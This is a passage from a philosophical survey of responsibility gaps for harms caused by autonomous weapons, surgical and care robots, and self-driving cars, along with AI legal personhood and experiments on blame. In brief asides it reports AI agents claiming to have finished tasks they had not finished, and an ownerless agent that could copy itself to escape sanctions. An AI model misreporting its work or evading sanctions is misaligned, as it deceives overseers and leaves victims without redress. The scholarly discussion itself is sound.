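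This is true, but recklessness is an ordinary fault. A reckless officer is to blame whether or not she has signed, so the argument faces the second horn of Kiener's first dilemma. Suppose two officers sign for aircraft of the same type, both knowing that the aircraft may act unexpectedly and both accepting the blame. The first sends hers to relieve a besieged town, after tests that put the chance of a wrongful attack at one in 10,000. The second sends his over a crowded city to save a few hours on a routine patrol, after tests that put the chance at one in ten. Only the second is reckless, and he would be to blame even if he hadn't signed.

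Knowing that a machine *might* do harm can't be enough for recklessness, because almost every action carries some risk. Champagne and Tonkens cite Susan Wolf's principle that equal recklessness deserves equal blame to suggest that someone who signs for an autonomous robot might deserve quite a lot of it. But the principle is a problem for their blank check. If two equally reckless managers each start a robot, and only one robot hurts someone, the managers deserve the same blame. Under the blank check, only one of them would receive it, because a signer becomes blameworthy only if her robot does something bad.

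A signature can still affect fault in a more modest way. An engineer who tells a town that a robot is safe, and that she will answer for it, gives people a reason to let it onto their pavements. If she hasn't tested it properly, she has misled them, which is a wrong she wouldn't have committed by staying silent. The signature also makes it harder for her to claim later that she didn't know the robot was unpredictable. But if she tested it thoroughly before giving the same assurance, and it caused harm through bad luck, she hasn't misled anyone.

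### The moral gambit

*A Moral Bind?* (2023) discusses a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. They would allow an army to use an autonomous weapon only if a human accepts responsibility beforehand for anything it does that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit". The person hopes the weapon will do no such thing, and accepts that others may hold her responsible if it does.

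Taddeo and Blanchard think responsibility should fall on people who played a key part in what the weapon did, and that these people should accept it as a judgment on their own moral character, not as representatives of the army. They criticise the blank check for assigning responsibility in name only. Their own version excludes high-ranking figureheads, but it makes Kiener's first dilemma more pressing, because an officer who took every reasonable care would have to accept a false judgment against her character.

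They think the gambit is permissible for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones. A weapon is lethal if the army's purpose in using it is to kill people or injure them permanently. A machine that an army sends to disable radar stations is non-lethal, even if it accidentally kills a technician.

The stakes give some support to this distinction. An army that destroys the wrong radar station can pay for a new one, but if a gambit with a lethal weapon fails, no one can bring back the dead. A lethal weapon can also kill someone wrongfully by making one mistake, choosing the wrong person, while a non-lethal weapon would have to choose the wrong target and also do more damage than the army intended.

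Still, a machine's purpose is only a rough guide to its risk. A machine that disables vehicles in a crowded city could easily kill more bystanders than an armed one that patrols an empty stretch of sea. If the gambit is wrong because it endangers life, it would be better to measure that danger directly. The distinction also shows that, for Taddeo and Blanchard, sincerely accepting responsibility isn't always enough. They would still tell a general who did so not to use a lethal machine.

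### A power to make oneself answerable

On Kiener's view, someone who makes herself answerable for a harm may have to apologise, find out how the victims are recovering and take steps to prevent the same thing from happening again, in addition to explaining the harm. None of these duties implies that she was at fault, so a careful person can take them on.

His main argument draws on David Owens's account of promising. Owens thinks that people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do, and that promises bind because they serve this interest. If a friend promises to drive you to hospital on Tuesday, you can hold him to it or release him. The promise gives you this authority even if he would have driven you anyway. He also has an interest in being able to give it to you, because this lets him meet your needs and helps to sustain the friendship.

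Kiener thinks people harmed by a machine have a similar interest. Suppose a surgical robot leaves a patient paralysed and nobody at the hospital was at fault. She wants to know what happened, but she also wants someone to owe her an explanation. A surgeon who explains out of kindness can stop when he tires of her questions. If he owes her the explanation, she can insist on it or tell him she has heard enough. Kiener thinks this gives her an active part in what happens after the injury and treats the injury as more than an insurance matter. The surgeon also benefits, because he can offer her something she values.

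The argument depends on the interests of both the patient and the surgeon, so it supports taking on answerability but not punishment. The patient might want someone imprisoned, but the surgeon has little interest in being able to make himself liable to imprisonment.

Kiener also offers a contractualist argument. Contractualists such as Scanlon hold that the correct moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Gary Watson argued that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that gives people the power to bind themselves by promising, and Kiener says the same about a power to take on answerability. His version of the power doesn't involve punishing innocent people or letting strangers interfere, which one might reasonably object to. This argument relies on the same interests as the comparison with promising, so it adds little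 independent support, but it allows someone who rejects Owens's theory to accept Kiener's conclusion.

It is less clear why anyone needs a new power when promising is available. The surgeon could promise the patient an explanation and regular visits, and she could release him from the promise whenever she liked. Kiener's best answer is that a real apology for something admits responsibility for it, so without responsibility the surgeon can only express regret. But a declaration may not be able to supply the responsibility that an apology requires. If the robot injured the patient on Tuesday, what the surgeon says on Wednesday can give him duties from then on, but it can't make it true that he was responsible on Tuesday.

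Kiener also considers the objection that the victim's needs might be enough to create these duties without any declaration. He replies that wanting someone to have a duty doesn't give them one. For example, he has no duty to paint his neighbour's house, however badly the neighbour wants him to have one. Serious needs can create a duty to help, but it is usually a general duty that the person in need has no right to enforce or waive. And if several people at a hospital could help, the patient knows whom to ask once one of them has made a declaration.

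### Who can take it on, and who would

Kiener restricts the power to people involved in developing or using the machine. A stranger who claimed responsibility for the paralysed patient could not explain anything, and might draw attention away from someone who could. Among those involved, an offer to take responsibility is worth more the closer the person was to the harm in time and place, and the more important her contribution was. These two measures can conflict. The surgeon was in the room, but an engineer who trained the robot two years earlier may have contributed more to what it did.

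Accepting the burden can be generous, and it can help to repair a relationship. Kiener thinks it can even be a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else is in a position to answer, because walking away would humiliate the victim. He quotes Adam Smith, who wrote that people regard a failure to apologise or atone as "the highest brutality".

But Kiener admits that someone who has a duty to come forward may still not do it, and that the responsibility gap may only narrow a little. He thinks institutions could do more by making answerability a condition of certain jobs, as Champagne and Tonkens propose for blame. A hospital could require the surgeon to answer for the robot, much as it already requires him to keep proper notes. Kiener thinks this would be fair because having to explain yourself is much less of a burden than being open to punishment. Even then, he says, nobody can guarantee that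 the gap will close completely.

The burden isn't always light, though. A surgeon may have to face a grieving family many times, and may worry that a lawyer will use his explanation against him. An employer who made a junior nurse answer for the robot would treat her unfairly even if nobody blamed her. A hospital could reasonably require people to answer for the robot only if they can find out what it did.

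### Coming forward afterwards

If the surgeon offers to take responsibility only after the operation has gone wrong, Champagne and Tonkens would class him as a martyr and reject the offer, although they agree with Kiener that people can come forward after a harm.

Kiener's view is close to that of the philosopher David Enoch, who imagines that your teenage son commits a crime. You didn't encourage it or raise him badly. Enoch calls parenting "a percentage game" and says that this time you lost. Even so, he thinks it would be morally wrong to answer hard questions by saying, correctly, that the crime wasn't yours. You ought to take responsibility in some sense, perhaps by apologising for your son. Enoch thinks you become responsible for the crime only when you do this, by an act of will. Nobody can take responsibility in this way for the movements of the planets, because they lie entirely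 outside anyone's agency.

Champagne and Tonkens answer that autonomous robots have no parents. But the parent in Enoch's example is the right person to come forward because she brought up her son. She never vouched for him, and she could speak for the first time after his arrest. The example therefore supports Kiener's requirement of involvement and counts against the requirement of prior consent. People are involved with robots too, since they build them, buy them and switch them on.

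Champagne and Tonkens also say, rightly, that nobody can promise an outcome after it is known. But a person who comes forward after a death is promising only to explain it, and she can make that promise at any time.

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that the people who design such systems have a duty to take responsibility. Goetze begins with a story from Paul Scharre, who led a sniper team in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters sent out a small girl as a scout, and she found the team and reported its position by radio. Scharre says that no one suggested shooting her, though international law would have allowed it. Autonomous drones in the team's place might have killed her. Drones might also mistake a mountain village for an insurgent base and kill a girl who is chatting to a friend on a walkie-talkie. In either case, the developers could say that they never intended this, and so could the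 politicians who bought the drones and the soldiers who activated them.

Goetze accepts that perhaps no computing professionals are to blame, but argues that they must still take responsibility because their agency is specially connected to the systems they develop. Goetze calls this moral entanglement, and treats it as one example of a wider kind of case, in which one agent is responsible, in some sense, for what another does. The duty, on this view, comes from moral norms that people already recognise, if only vaguely, whereas a new law or professional code that simply assigned responsibility to someone would be arbitrary. Goetze also worries that while responsibility remains unclear, technologists can accept praise for their inventions and deflect demands to repair the harm.

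That last point is persuasive. A company that advertises how many lives its drones have saved can't easily claim that it has nothing to do with the deaths they cause. But Goetze thinks the developers escape blame partly because they are far from the harm and because many people share the work. Those facts also weaken the special connection. A boy has one or two parents, whereas thousands of people may have written some part of a drone's software, and most of them may never have heard of the drone. Either nearly all of them are entangled with it, or very few are and we need a way to choose them.

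### The lorry driver

In his later work, Kiener argues that people can be answerable for a faultless harm without any declaration. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who has taken every care hits and kills a child. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the sorrow of someone who wishes his own actions hadn't led to a tragedy.

In *Strict Moral Answerability*, a talk at Oxford, Kiener explains that many philosophers think the driver isn't responsible for the child's death because he couldn't have foreseen the accident or prevented it when it happened, and nothing else was wrong with his conduct. An article with the same title (2024) presents the case as the Lorry Driver Paradox, three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. It seems that the driver isn't responsible for the death, that he nevertheless owes the child's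 parents an answer that a bystander doesn't owe them, and that nobody owes such an answer for something he isn't responsible for. Kiener rejects the first claim and says the driver is responsible, although he isn't to blame.

He calls this strict answerability. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, gives two conditions that are together enough for it:

1. The person caused the harm, or contributed to causing it.
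2. She already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Every driver has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. This driver met that obligation by taking all proper care, but he still caused the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The parents can therefore require him to say how he was driving and why, and to acknowledge his part in the death. They are entitled to hear it from him even if the police have already told them everything. A short answer may be enough, such as that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. But Shoemaker explicitly denies that the driver is answerable, because the death doesn't reflect the driver's judgment.

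Kiener supports his view with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something doesn't disappear when we fail to do it. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and couldn't, you now have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least saying sorry. Kiener thinks the next best thing for the driver, who can't undo the death, is to answer for it.

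Unlike the parent in Gardner's example, who didn't do what she had a reason to do, the driver seems to have left nothing undone if his obligation was only to take care. Kiener accepts that the driver fully met his obligation, and relies instead on the mismatch between what the driver's precautions were for and what happened. He calls his argument an inference to the best explanation, not a knockdown argument.

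Kiener wants to explain our reaction to a driver who shrugs and says that the death was bad luck and has nothing to do with him. The parents would expect something more from this driver than from a passenger who shrugged, even though both would be callous. Kiener's theory explains this difference, which would be puzzling if the driver were merely callous and owed the parents sympathy but not an answer.

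### Too many people to ask

If an AI system is driving the lorry, Kiener says, software engineers, testers, safety regulators, interface designers, consultants and users may all have contributed to a fatal accident, and each had some obligation to guard against such accidents. In his example, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally misclassifies a brief gap in the fog as safe conditions. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. The software or the tyres alone would not have caused the crash, and neither Carol nor Dan was at fault.

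On Kiener's account, both are answerable for the whole crash. A person either is answerable or isn't, although someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may be right to approach her first. Kiener concludes that AI usually leaves a victim with an abundance of responsible people. It is then impractical to make all of them answer, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

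Requiring that an answerable person caused the harm sometimes excludes people a victim would want to hear from. In another of Kiener's examples, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and if they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have had the same effect. Kiener says that only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system never came into play. But anyone injured would want to know that the backup was faulty too, and so would the next person to ride in the car. Carol may have a duty to tell them and repair the fault, but that duty can't come from having caused this crash.

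Kiener argues that if people had a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, it isn't clear why they would also need blame. This is his reply to the objection that a gap remains because nobody is to blame. An inquiry might still discover that someone was at fault, and blame could then be appropriate. He thinks those who still see a gap should explain what is missing when everyone involved has answered and the inquiry has found no fault.

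### What is left for a volunteer

A blank check is supposed to supply a responsible person where there would otherwise be none. If Kiener is right, many people already owe the victims an answer, and a person who volunteers makes it fair to turn to her in particular. She gives others permission to hold her answerable, so choosing her isn't arbitrary. This also answers the main objection to his earlier view, that people can't create responsibility just by claiming it.

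Kiener's 2025 book draws a useful comparison with a state's waiver of immunity in international law. A state that waives its immunity gives up a protection that would have prevented a foreign court from hearing a claim against it, but the waiver doesn't create the claim.

However, it may be fair to single someone out even if nobody has volunteered. Kiener himself says that it can be right to approach the person with the greatest responsibility first. The paralysed patient could reasonably start with her surgeon, and go on to the manufacturer if he can't explain what the robot did. A public inquiry can question dozens of people, so it is sometimes practical to deal with all the main contributors. This is harder for a victim who has to do it alone and can't make a company reply to her letters.

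A volunteer also can't answer for everyone. Kiener defines answering for your conduct as giving your own reasons for it. Dan can explain why he chose those tyres, but he can't justify Carol's decision about when the car should speed up. If he volunteers, the victims will have someone to approach, but Carol still owes them an answer. A hospital could sensibly appoint one doctor to deal with the patient's family and make her responsible for getting replies from the robot's manufacturer, but her appointment shouldn't allow everyone else to stay silent.

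Naming that doctor before anyone switches the robot on is still useful, since a family shouldn't have to spend months finding out whom to ask. But the doctor would be answerable even without being named. The officer who launches Sparrow's aircraft contributes to the bombing and has an obligation to guard against unlawful killing, so she owes the relatives of the dead an answer whether or not she has signed anything. The engineers who trained the aircraft owe them an answer too.

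## Whether justice can be done with no human answering

If Kiener is right, many people usually owe an answer to the victim of a machine. Other writers doubt that justice requires any of them to give one. Some think it is enough to compensate the victim, and some think we should stop wanting to find a culprit. Others would let the machine, or the organisation that runs it, take the place of a responsible person.

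A case from Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, helps to compare these views. A good care home uses robots to help its elderly residents stand up. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped to develop the robots, which adjust their speed and pressure to each person. One day a resident called Tom makes a request to the robot in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this, and we can assume for now that nobody was negligent.

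### Paying the victim

The legal theorist Randy Barnett thinks criminal justice should aim at restitution rather than punishment. In *Restitution*, Barnett (1977) objects that a prison term has no rational connection with the harm the victim suffered, and that the victim gains little from it. He adds that if the aim is to deter others, it doesn't matter whether the person punished committed the crime, as long as the public thinks he did. *Justice of Restitution* (Barnett, 1980) describes a crime as one person's offence against another's rights, for which the criminal must make reparation to the victim.

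This suits Tom well, since he needs treatment for his shoulders and imprisoning someone wouldn't help him. But Barnett's theory requires an offender, and there is none in Tom's case. Anyone applying it to machines has to go further than Barnett and say that Tom should get his money even though nobody wronged him.

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, notes that a victim who sues over harm done by a machine usually has to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, which is difficult if the machine learned to do something its maker never expected. But a legislature could make the owner or maker pay without that proof, or set up a social insurance fund. White and Baum (2017), in *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, also think liability law can handle current and near-future robots. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski would avoid the responsibility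 gap by modelling liability for machines on the rule that makes employers liable for what their staff do at work, and by giving restitution priority over retribution.

Removing the threat of punishment might also help victims find out what happened. Barnett argues that harsh and arbitrary penalties give defendants a reason to obstruct the search for truth, and lead courts to add safeguards that slow cases down. A care home manager who feared prison might delete the robot's records, whereas one who knew an insurer would pay could hand them over.

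But someone has to ask for the records. Suppose the home's insurer pays Tom $90,000, which covers his treatment, a carer while he recovers, and a fair sum for the pain, but tells him nothing about the accident. He doesn't know whether the robot misheard him, or heard him correctly and misjudged his strength. He doesn't know whether the same robot will lift him tomorrow. If the robot had already injured two other residents and the managers had ignored this, he would never find out, because the insurer pays the same amount either way and may see no reason to investigate. Tom can't rely on our assumption that nobody was negligent, and payment without an inquiry can hide conduct that deserves condemnation.

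A defender of restitution can reply that the insurer should have to investigate and send Tom a report. This would answer much of the objection. If the report showed that everyone had taken proper care, there would be no fault to condemn, and Tom would know what had happened to him. He might still want the manager to visit him and apologise, but it isn't obvious that justice requires a visit or an apology.

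If the report showed that the managers had ignored the earlier injuries, paying Tom would not be enough. Holmgren (1983) argues in *Punishment as Restitution* that crime causes a loss to the community as well as to the immediate victim, and that the community may use legal sanctions to obtain restitution for that loss. For instance, the other residents can no longer trust the home to keep them safe, and paying Tom does not restore that trust.

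Payment also seems less adequate when the machine has killed people on purpose. If an army sent a cheque to the relatives of the soldiers in Sparrow's example and told them nothing, it would seem to be treating wrongful killing as a routine expense. Even if the sum were generous, the army would not have acknowledged to them that the bombing was wrong.

### Giving up retribution

Danaher thinks lawmakers can close the gap in compensation, but that what he calls the retribution gap is harder to close. When people suffer harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its injuries, and people will want to punish the robots or the companies that made them, but neither will usually deserve it. On Danaher's account, someone deserves retribution only if she intended the harm, was recklessly indifferent to it or was grossly negligent.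 An engineer who made an ordinary careless mistake might have to pay damages, but she wouldn't deserve retribution.

Danaher cites evidence that the wish to punish is deep-seated. All human societies have practices of blame and punishment, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to punish more blameworthy offenders more severely. When Barnett attacked punishment in 1977, he quoted the philosopher Walter Kaufmann's view that "the faith in retributive justice is all but dead". If Danaher's evidence is right, people still want retribution even if they have mostly lost that faith.

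Danaher is worried about the gap's social effects, but he isn't objecting to robots, and unlike Sparrow he doesn't say that the gap urgently needs filling. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, mentions one of these effects, the danger that people who can't get any satisfaction from punishing a robot will make scapegoats of its programmers. People may also attack the machines. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

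These are good reasons to take the wish seriously, but they don't show that it would be unjust to leave it unsatisfied. Retributivists believe that guilty people deserve punishment, so if nobody is guilty of injuring Tom, they have no reason to object when nobody is punished. They would consider it unjust to punish someone anyway, because that person would be innocent.

Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, attacks the wish itself. He classes it as a deontological intuition, roughly a feeling that something is right or wrong regardless of its consequences, and tries to debunk it. Debunking arguments explain a belief by a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true, so that having the belief isn't good evidence for it. Danaher cites research that could support such an argument. It suggests that human brains are quick to see an agent behind a moving object,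 and that punishing people activates the brain's reward circuit. If so, we might well feel an urge to punish someone for Tom's injury whether or not anyone deserved it.

Evolution could explain many other moral feelings too. It probably made parents feel that they must protect their children, but few people conclude that parents have no duty to do so. A debunker therefore has to show that retributive feelings are less reliable than the moral feelings he wants to keep. The argument is also most convincing when an engineer was careful, but retributivists already agree that nobody should punish her. If the engineer hid a defect, our anger responds to something she did, and it could be justified even if evolution explains why we are capable of it.

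Königs argues that responsibility gaps may exist without being much of a problem. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because a responsibility gap is undesirable by definition, just as a calamity is. But a calamity is bad because people suffer in it. Tom suffers because of his shoulders, and whether the lack of a culprit makes his situation any worse is an open question that a definition can't settle.

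Champagne's better argument is that deterrence is a reason to keep some pressure on the people who deploy machines. Königs can accept this argument, since he thinks careless and malicious people are still to blame.

Giving up retribution would protect innocent people from punishment, but Tom would still need someone to pay for his treatment and tell him what went wrong.

### Blaming the machine

Sparrow rules out punishing a machine because it can't suffer. Some philosophers think the ability to suffer is too strict a requirement. Champagne and Tonkens quote Coeckelbergh, who would ask about the moral significance of how a machine appears to us instead of how moral it really is. They also quote Gogoshin, who holds that robots can be morally responsible if they reliably behave in line with their society's moral rules, whatever goes on inside them. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural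 Moral Communities*, is more cautious. He says AI isn't similar enough to us to bear the same sorts of responsibility, but he locates responsibility mainly in a community's attitudes and practices, which can adapt to artificial agents.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps is an older disagreement about reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible just means being the target of a community's reactive attitudes, a community that came to resent robots would make them responsible. But if resentment is fitting only when its target has certain capacities, a whole community could be wrong to resent robots.

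The essay in The Gradient argues that future military robots could have the relevant capacities. A robot that works among people has to cope with situations its programmers never imagined, so it must be able to learn from criticism. The essay uses the term "machine guilt" for an internal state that represents an act as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its values so that it doesn't do the same thing again. The robot need not feel anything. The essay claims that such a robot would deserve blame, because two purposes of blame, judging that an act was wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, can both be achieved with this robot.

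The essay concedes that harmless treatment may not strictly count as punishment, so it uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. It argues that if we hurt human offenders only because the pain of guilt teaches them something, we should be glad that robots can learn the lesson without pain. If we hurt offenders because we enjoy it, something is wrong with our reasons for punishing people.

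However, the essay acknowledges that designers could make a robot that corrects itself as soon as someone tells it it did wrong. It is then hard to see what punishment* would add. Destroying the robot would prevent it from using what it had learned. Disabling it for a month would express condemnation, but the army would be condemning its own equipment, and hardly anyone would lose by it. The essay suggests that this might show the enemy that the army takes their lives seriously. But the relatives of the dead might think that an army that took those lives seriously would question its officers.

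Champagne and Tonkens call blaming robots "pretense". They argue that we can't be sure what goes on in other people's minds, but we built the robots and know that they don't care about our disapproval. They compare pretending otherwise to ending illiteracy by acting as if illiterate people weren't people. Anyone who ignores the facts to solve this problem, they say, has to explain why we shouldn't ignore them to solve others. They also worry that blaming the robot will let the people at fault escape notice.

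Champagne and Tonkens give a historical example from Falaise, France. In 1386, the townspeople dressed a pig that had harmed infants in a new suit of men's clothes and hanged it in front of a crowd. Champagne and Tonkens accept that trials like this may have given a community an outlet for its anger and a way to affirm its values. But they think it odd to say that justice was done, especially if the pig's owner went unpunished.

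The pig could suffer but had no idea what it had done wrong or why people were hanging it, so the trial also shows that suffering isn't enough to make punishment just. The Gradient's robot, by contrast, can process criticism but feels nothing. If understanding matters most, the robot is a better candidate for punishment than the pig, and the comparison damages the essay less than it seems to.

A machine might also be the best source of an explanation. In Sparrow's example, only the aircraft had reasons for bombing the column, and the officer can only guess what they were. If the aircraft could report them accurately, the relatives would learn something that no human could tell them. But a machine's account of itself can be wrong. Baum and colleagues mention agents that reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. An inquiry should therefore treat the aircraft's account as evidence to check,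 and it would still need to find out from other sources why anyone sent the aircraft out.

Abbott, whom Champagne and Tonkens also quote, suggests treating robots as we treat companies, which belong to our legal community but not our moral one. He thinks punishing an AI might change how its developers, owners and users behave. Champagne and Tonkens answer that people are content to punish companies because they know real people will eventually feel the fines. Likewise, if a penalty on the care home's robot works only because it costs the home money, a court could make the home pay directly.

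### Machines without owners

A court can't hold an owner responsible for harm done by an AI agent if there is no owner to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The paper proposes treating the agent itself as a legal person in such cases, without claiming that it is conscious. It describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

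The paper's model is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind a chain of companies in another country, so courts allow a claim against the ship itself. Officials arrest it, and if nobody comes forward to defend it and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim. In the same way, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money or order the "arrest" of its software.

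A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. The paper gives two reasons to doubt that this would be enough: sponsors can die or hide, and those who can be found may say that they didn't control or foresee what the agent did. The second isn't a reason for AI personhood, since the law could make sponsors pay whether or not they foresaw the harm. The first is more serious, because a rule can't create a sponsor for an agent already running without one.

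Making the agent a legal person helps the victim only if the agent has assets to seize. The paper suggests requiring agents to hold capital or insurance, and compares this to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with, which limited the owner's losses. Suppose an agent with a $50,000 deposit cheats 200 customers out of $2,000 each. They lose $400,000 in total, and each gets back $250. Insurance could cover the rest, but an insurer would want to know who was running the agent before insuring it.

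A ship also can't copy itself and continue under another name, but an agent might. The paper compares this to closing a company to escape its debts and opening a new one. To prevent it, the paper suggests registering agents under permanent identities and having the companies that supply the underlying AI models refuse service to any agent under sanction. This would depend heavily on those companies, which the paper assumes are already accountable.

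If the system worked, it would compensate some victims who would otherwise get nothing, and it would stop the agent from harming anyone else. Victims might still learn little about why the agent harmed them. The proposal is most useful as a last resort, because if an owner could escape liability by giving an agent legal personhood and a small deposit, more victims would end up like the 200 customers.

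### Holding an organisation responsible

Most machines have owners, often a company, a hospital or an army. An organisation may be able to do more for a victim than any of its members. The company that made Tom's robot has the test results and can probably afford to pay him. If the engineer who trained the robot has retired, Tom can still write to the company.

It is less clear that a company can answer in Kiener's sense, which involves giving your own reasons for what you did. A company has something like reasons. Its minutes might record that the directors chose a faster lifting speed because care homes were short of staff, and it can defend that decision or reverse it. But it needs people to speak for it, and they may have had nothing to do with the decision. If the company sends a lawyer who joined last week, Tom will get an official explanation and perhaps an apology. Some victims would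 be satisfied with that, while others would want to hear from someone involved in the decision.

A company can also be at fault when none of its employees is. Suppose one team at the robot company tests how well the robot recognizes speech, another tests how it lifts, and both do their work properly, but nobody has the job of testing speech and lifting together in a noisy room. Each employee did what the company asked of her, but the company failed to arrange an obvious test. A court could therefore truthfully condemn the company, but not a careful employee just because she had agreed in advance to take the blame.

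Fines are a blunt way to express this. Champagne and Tonkens are right that real people eventually bear them, but those people are often the wrong ones. A $10 million fine on a company with 5 million shares costs its shareholders $2 a share. A retired teacher with 1,000 shares loses $2,000, while the director who cancelled the noise tests and has since moved to another company may lose nothing. It seems reasonable to make shareholders help compensate Tom, because they profit from the robots, but the teacher has done nothing to deserve punishment. One could say that the fine punishes the company and that her loss is only a side effect, like the suffering of a prisoner's children, but the director still escapes. If a public hospital or an army pays the fine, the money comes from taxpayers.

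Champagne doubts that blaming companies makes sense if their robots are truly autonomous. Even a company run by saints, he says, would have no control over what such a robot did after its release. He compares the robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys, and asks whether we would give police officers a gun like that. Presumably we wouldn't, but if a police chief did and one of the bullets decided to hit a bystander, people would question the chief about issuing the guns. Whoever hands a decision to a robot can likewise answer for that choice.

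Porter builds a theory of responsibility on this idea. On her view, people who delegate a task to an autonomous system are responsible for the harm it does, even if they could neither control nor foresee it. She calls these people principals and divides them into two groups. Some hand over the task on the spot, as the care home's manager, David, does when he puts the robots to work. Others design, limit and approve the system beforehand for that kind of task.

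For Porter, being responsible in this sense means that the harm is attributable to you, so others can morally appraise your conduct. It doesn't mean that you are to blame. Principals are to blame if they were negligent, or if the machine's purpose didn't justify the risk to people. David's robots help the residents and spare the staff exhausting work, which is probably a good enough reason to use them. He is therefore responsible for Tom's injury but not to blame. If he had bought the same robots only to impress investors, he might be to blame for the same injury.

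Porter's account resembles Kiener's strict answerability, but it may give victims a shorter list of people to approach. In Kiener's example of the car in the fog, a mechanic who fitted Dan's tyres might well be answerable too. But he didn't delegate any driving, so he isn't a principal on Porter's account. There could still be many principals, since many people may take part in designing and approving a car.

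A critic could object that we don't usually treat delegation this way. If David hires a well-qualified carer who suddenly attacks Tom, we blame the carer. Porter says that human delegates sometimes share responsibility with the people who delegate to them, while present-day machines can't. But David doesn't become guiltier because the robot can't share responsibility, just as Steven Green's superiors wouldn't take on his guilt if he were absent from the case. This is a good objection to punishing David for what the robot did, but a much weaker one to asking him why he gave it the job, since he could expect the same question about the carer.

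If Porter is right, an organisation can't answer in place of its members. The care home can pay Tom and accept criticism of its procedures, but David still owes him an account of his own decision.

### Which kinds of justice each position delivers

| Position | What it delivers | What it leaves undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying the victim | Repair, whether or not anyone was at fault | Condemnation, and explanation unless someone has to investigate |
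| Giving up retribution | Protection for people who don't deserve punishment | Repair and explanation |
| Punishing the machine | Correction of the machine, and perhaps condemnation of what it did | Repair, and an account of why people used the machine |
| Making the machine a legal person | Repair, up to the value of what a court can seize | Explanation, and punishment of anyone who hid behind the machine |
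| Holding an organisation responsible | Repair, explanation, and condemnation if the organisation was at fault | Punishment of guilty individuals |

Some of these positions work well together. An insurer could pay Tom, an inquiry could tell him what happened, and a court could condemn the robot's maker if the inquiry found that it had skipped an obvious test. Only a guilty individual would then be missing, and justice can't require one if nobody is guilty. Sparrow's case is harder, because the bombing would have been a war crime if a pilot had done it. The army could pay the relatives, explain what the aircraft did and publicly condemn the bombing. Sparrow would still object that nobody had taken responsibility for the decision to kill those soldiers.

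## Experiments on blame and on overseers who expect to answer

Philosophers who write about autonomous machines often rely on predictions about how people would react to a harm. Danaher predicts that people injured by robots will look for someone to punish. Champagne and Tonkens expect readers to find blame more justified when the person who activated a robot had promised to answer for it. Psychologists test such reactions by giving people a short invented story, called a vignette, and asking how much blame each character deserves. The results can show whether the public would accept a rule about who has to answer for harm, but not whether the rule is just, because most people in a town can want to punish someone who is innocent.

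Other experiments test whether people decide more carefully when they expect to explain their decision. These experiments are relevant to the claim that vouching for a machine would make activators more careful.

### Approving decisions or only supervising them

Rules for AI often distinguish a person who must approve each of a machine's decisions from one who watches and steps in only when necessary. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tested whether ordinary people care about this difference. In the first experiment, 260 participants read about a hospital's triage system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. Depending on the version, a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, intervened only when necessary, or had no part in the decisions once the system was running. Participants then rated how responsible the system, the nurse, the IT staff who designed it and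 the hospital's board were for the death.

The ratings barely changed depending on whether the nurse approved the decisions or only supervised them. Removing her from the loop changed the ratings of all three human parties, most of all hers, but left the system's rating about the same. So participants seem to have cared whether she had a role, but not how much that role allowed her to do. A nurse who approves every decision has a chance to catch each error, while one who supervises a busy system may never see a fatal error.

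The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied the quality of the design. In some versions the system failed to respond to the considerations that the relevant people would think decisive, and nobody who understood its abilities and limits stood behind what it did. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more in these versions, though design quality explained only about 2% of the variation in blame ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. They didn't blame the nurse any less. She could fairly object, since a badly designed system is harder to oversee, and Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes her position well.

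These results come from a short conference abstract, and each participant read about a single fictional death. A jury that heard a week of evidence about what the nurse could see on her screen might judge her differently.

### When a person and a machine both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three earlier experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines. The experiments were run online in the United States, with 786, 779 and 973 participants. In each story, a car killed at least one pedestrian. Some of the cars had two drivers, one to drive and the other to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. The two ratings didn't differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

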